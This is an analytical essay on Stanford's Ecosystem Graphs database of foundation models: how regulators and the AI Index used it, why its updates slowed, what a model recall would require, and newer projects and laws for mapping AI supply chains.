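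In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), access through an API was the most common type of release in 2025, with 45 of 95 models, and companies made 91.6% of the total. These figures are not directly comparable with the 66% for 2023, because the AI Index now takes its data from the research group Epoch AI, which selects "notable" models for reasons such as technical advances or many citations. An apparent decline in openness in the narrower sense could therefore partly reflect the change of list.

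The decline in disclosure also makes hubs like The Pile harder to find. Researchers can trace a fine-tuned model to its base model through its Hugging Face page, but they can't trace it further to the training data if the base model's developer hasn't named it. A dataset could now be as widely used as The Pile was in 2023 without outsiders being able to tell.

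## Who has used it, and is it still current?

In May 2023, two months after the database's launch, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened a review of foundation models to learn how the market might develop. It initially proposed building its own database. Bommasani and colleagues say the regulator then approached them and, after several months of discussion, used Ecosystem Graphs instead. They advised its staff on how to analyse the data and handle gaps, which mattered because the licence was unknown for more than half of the models. The regulator published its first report that September, including counts of open models and of each developer's models.

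The Competition and Markets Authority used the database again for a short update in April 2024. It reported that developers had released over 120 foundation models since September, bringing "the overall number of known FMs globally to over 330". This overstates the database's coverage, because the count included only the models Stanford's annotators had chosen to record. In its own technical report, published five days later, the regulator listed Hugging Face as hosting more than 500,000 model versions, many adapted from other models.

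The figures also suggest that annotators added many models late. If about 120 of the 330 models were new since September, about 210 were older, yet the database had only 160 in mid-August 2023. At that year's average pace, new releases between mid-August and the September report would account for only about a dozen of the extra 50. The regulator's count for the latest few months was therefore probably too low when it was published.

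### One source among several

Bommasani and colleagues call the database the Competition and Markets Authority's "primary means" of market surveillance. That fairly describes how the regulator counted models, but not its review as a whole. The regulator says it reviewed public information and talked extensively to stakeholders. It invited written comments, met more than 30 stakeholders to discuss its first report, held a workshop for 45 people from universities and civil society, and consulted about 20 stakeholders in a further round in 2024.

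The regulator worried most that a few large technology companies could use their existing power to dominate the new market. Its evidence for this came from sources other than Ecosystem Graphs. One diagram in the update shows where Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple operate, from computing power to finished products. For the technical report, staff used public sources to map the partnerships and investments of these five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia, and found more than 90 since 2019. Most didn't seem to involve buying half or more of the partner, and often several of the six had backed the same developer.

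Ecosystem Graphs couldn't have supplied that map, because it doesn't record investments or contracts as links. Elsewhere in their paper, Bommasani and colleagues more accurately call the database "a primary resource" for the regulator.

### From the AI Index to Epoch AI

The 2024 AI Index relied on the database more heavily, using it as the only source for all five of its analyses of foundation models. These covered the number of models, how developers released them, and which sectors, organisations and countries they came from. The AI Index team added facts such as the location of each company's headquarters. Stanford CRFM belongs to the institute that publishes the AI Index, so this was not quite an outside endorsement.

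By the 2026 edition, the AI Index was taking its figures on model releases from Epoch AI. The reason for the switch is unclear, but Epoch AI had some advantages. Owen and Rahman name 32 people who collected the data in the documentation for its database, whereas five people designed Ecosystem Graphs and did most of its upkeep. Epoch AI also estimates figures such as a model's size and the computing power used to train it, where a Stanford annotator would enter "unknown".

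In their acknowledgements, Owen and Rahman list Ecosystem Graphs among 11 sources where Epoch AI found models to include. Some of Stanford's work may therefore still reach the AI Index through Epoch AI, though they say only that each source supplied "one or more" models.

The regulator and the AI Index both used the database as a list, to count models by date, developer, country or access status. They didn't need the dependencies for these counts. Those dependencies were the main feature that set Ecosystem Graphs apart, so it was fairly easy to replace with another list.

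### What a recall would take

Dependencies are essential, however, for anything like the car recalls that Bommasani and colleagues use as a comparison. In a recall, drivers' complaints to a government hotline are traced upstream to the faulty part, and warnings then go downstream to every car that contains it.

LAION-5B is a good test case because the feared contamination turned out to be real. The database could help with some steps in a recall, but most of them need more than the database.

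| Step | What the database can supply | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Report a fault | The developer's feedback channel, if it has one | A public system for reporting incidents |
| Trace its source | Upstream links from the faulty products | Investigators with access to the data |
| Find what else is affected | Downstream links, such as LAION-5B to Stable Diffusion to Reimagine | A legal duty to disclose dependencies |
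| Warn people | The names of the organisations responsible | A duty to pass warnings on to customers |
| Repair or withdraw | Nothing | A safety standard and an authority to enforce it |

Companies already handle some problem reports privately. If a student reports a mistake by Khan Academy's tutor, Khan Academy and OpenAI can probably work out whether GPT-4 caused it. But such arrangements cover only companies that work closely together, and they don't let users report problems directly to the model's developer.

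A recall would also be harder for some models than for others. OpenAI can replace a faulty model on its own servers, and every product that uses it through the API gets the new version. Stability AI can't do this for Stable Diffusion, because people have downloaded the weights and can keep running them. Unlike a car with defective brakes, a model trained on a contaminated dataset isn't necessarily dangerous, so somebody would have to test each model on the list. Nobody can tell from the database who should pay for those tests.

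### Fewer new entries after early 2024

The database must also be current to serve as a recall list. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues described it as "updated weekly". Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) provide the best later evidence in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. They used a copy from 1 March 2025, kept 418 models released up to 28 February 2025, and dropped 17 others because their launch dates were ambiguous.

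| Date | Models in the database | Average monthly increase since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2023 | 128 | |
| 16 August 2023 | 160 | 6 |
| 8 April 2024 | over 330 | about 22 |
| 1 March 2025 | 435 | about 10 |

The database was therefore still growing in early 2025, but at less than half its earlier pace. Cebrian and colleagues merged duplicate entries, so the last figure may be slightly low. They would have had to merge about 130 duplicates, though, to explain the whole slowdown.

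The record for 2024 looks especially incomplete. Cebrian and colleagues count more than 180 models for 2023, up from the 149 in the AI Index, so annotators had kept adding older models. If the earlier counts for 2021 and 2022 still held, at most about 140 models remain for January 2024 through February 2025. Developers are unlikely to have released fewer notable models in those 14 months than in 2023, given the pace of releases in the spring of 2024.

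This affects what researchers can conclude from the data. For example, Cebrian and colleagues report that the number of organisations producing models dipped in 2024, but the dip may only mean that annotators had fallen behind. They also describe a "monthly crawler" that gathers new releases, whereas Bommasani and colleagues say they tracked releases manually every day. Either the method had changed or Cebrian and colleagues misunderstood it. Researchers who think software collects the data are less likely to suspect a backlog.

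It is unclear whether anyone has added models since March 2025. CRFM doesn't seem to have announced an end to the project. In an undated copy of its GitHub page, Bommasani and colleagues call it "an ongoing effort" and invite contributions, but such pages often stay up after work has stopped. Until someone checks the latest entries, it is safest to treat the database as a good source for 2023, a patchy one for 2024, and not a source for current models.

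### Volunteers and company representatives

Bommasani and colleagues hoped from the start that a community would eventually maintain the database. By 2024 several volunteers had made extensive contributions, but the team still did most of the work and expected its own efforts to be "increasingly insufficient" as the number of assets grew. To attract more help, the team planned to publicly recognize the most active contributors, but had no scheme for paying them.

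Under the Ecosystem Graphs plan, company representatives would get regular reminders to update the database, similar to quarterly financial reporting. Companies could eventually build the updates into their internal processes, since they probably track most of this information already. No company is known to have appointed a representative.

The paper compares Ecosystem Graphs with Wikipedia and the US Census, which people maintain because so many others find them useful. The Census also depends on funding from Congress and a law that requires people to answer. Wikipedia relies on volunteers, whom it can recruit from its enormous readership. Filling in 20 fields about a language model takes some expertise, and few people will ever read the result. The AI Index and the Competition and Markets Authority benefited from the work but had no obligation to maintain it.

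Companies have even less reason to help. Bommasani and colleagues argue that rivals already know much of what companies hide, but a developer that names its training data also gives information to copyright holders who might sue. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes similar risks from naming upstream models, which could reveal that the developer broke a licence or lead a competitor to accuse it of model theft for training on the competitor's outputs. A voluntary scheme gives companies little in return for taking these risks.

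### Newer maps of dependencies

Three projects from 2026 do parts of what Ecosystem Graphs does, and all three collected their own data. Hong and colleagues trace what went into 15 families of models. They recorded 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 datasets, models and other ingredients by hand, following some chains for nine steps. Their map of Olmo 3, an unusually well-documented family of open models, has 1,357 links, nearly four times as many as all of Ecosystem Graphs had in March 2023.

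They also label each link with one of 13 types, such as "training data", "data filtering" or "model adaptation", so readers can see how a fault might spread. For example, they cite Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4, which says that an early version of the model repeated false statements generated by Claude 3 because Anthropic had inadvertently trained it on them. An arrow between the two models in Ecosystem Graphs wouldn't have shown whether Anthropic had reused Claude 3's parameters or the text it generated.

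But Model Maps only show what a chosen model was built from. They can show whether one of the 15 families used a contaminated dataset, but they don't list the products built on those families, so they would be of little use for warning the public.

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) uses an AI agent to trace what models were built from. Its system, ModSleuth, uses Anthropic's Claude Code to read official papers, code and model pages, then repeats the search for each dependency it finds. It recovered 1,060 dependencies for four releases, including some the developers did not know about. For example, it found that a dataset used to train the small language model SmolLM3 had been filtered with a classifier trained using Meta's Llama, so Llama's licence might matter to people using the dataset.

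Adhikesaven and colleagues argue that these chains have become too complex for humans to trace, but Hong and colleagues' work suggests that a team willing to put in the effort can still do it, at least for 15 families. The case for automation is strong for keeping such maps current as new models come out, since updates to Ecosystem Graphs slowed even though its records were much simpler.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) also automate the work in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, but they map organisations instead of assets. Bommasani and Liang, who helped design Ecosystem Graphs, are co-authors. Software searches Google month by month for news about 36 major developers, and a language model extracts the relationships from each article or press release. By the end of October 2026, the project had collected more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, it had 4,520 organisations and 37,472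 links, including the investments and partnerships that the Competition and Markets Authority had to map for itself.

The team checked 50 random relationships against their sources to test the accuracy of the extraction. For 45 of them, every detail they checked was correct. One had the wrong status, "proposed" instead of "established", and the sources for the other four were no longer accessible. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and checking recorded relationships can't show how many are missing. The searches are in English and start from well-known developers, so they could miss companies elsewhere, much as Ecosystem Graphs missed Korean models.

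Automation also doesn't uncover what companies keep secret. An AI agent can read far more documents than a Stanford annotator could, but that doesn't make GPT-4's training data any easier to find in them. Cen and colleagues can't see private deals, and Adhikesaven and colleagues warn that a model may appear to have few dependencies because its developer disclosed little.

### Scores and legal duties

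Another approach is to pressure the companies themselves. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and applies stricter criteria to several indicators so that companies earn points only for useful information. A poor score can embarrass a company, whereas an "unknown" on one of hundreds of ecosystem cards is unlikely to. But the index covers far fewer developers than the database and doesn't link their models to one another or to products. A buyer can use it to see that a company is secretive, but not to find out which products would be affected if the company's training data turned out to be contaminated.

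Laws can go further, because companies can't simply decline to take part. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Most must also give technical information to businesses that build on their models. An arrow in Ecosystem Graphs shows much the same relationship, but the Act's information goes to those businesses, not the public, so outsiders can't use it to trace a fault from one company to the next.

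Hong and colleagues want transparency rules to cover upstream dependencies as well as training data. Under such a rule, a developer would have to name the other models it had used to write, filter or label its data. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments could also legally require the upkeep of a shared record. That would address the two problems volunteers couldn't solve, missing information and a shortage of labour, but a regulator would still have to check that companies' reports were true.
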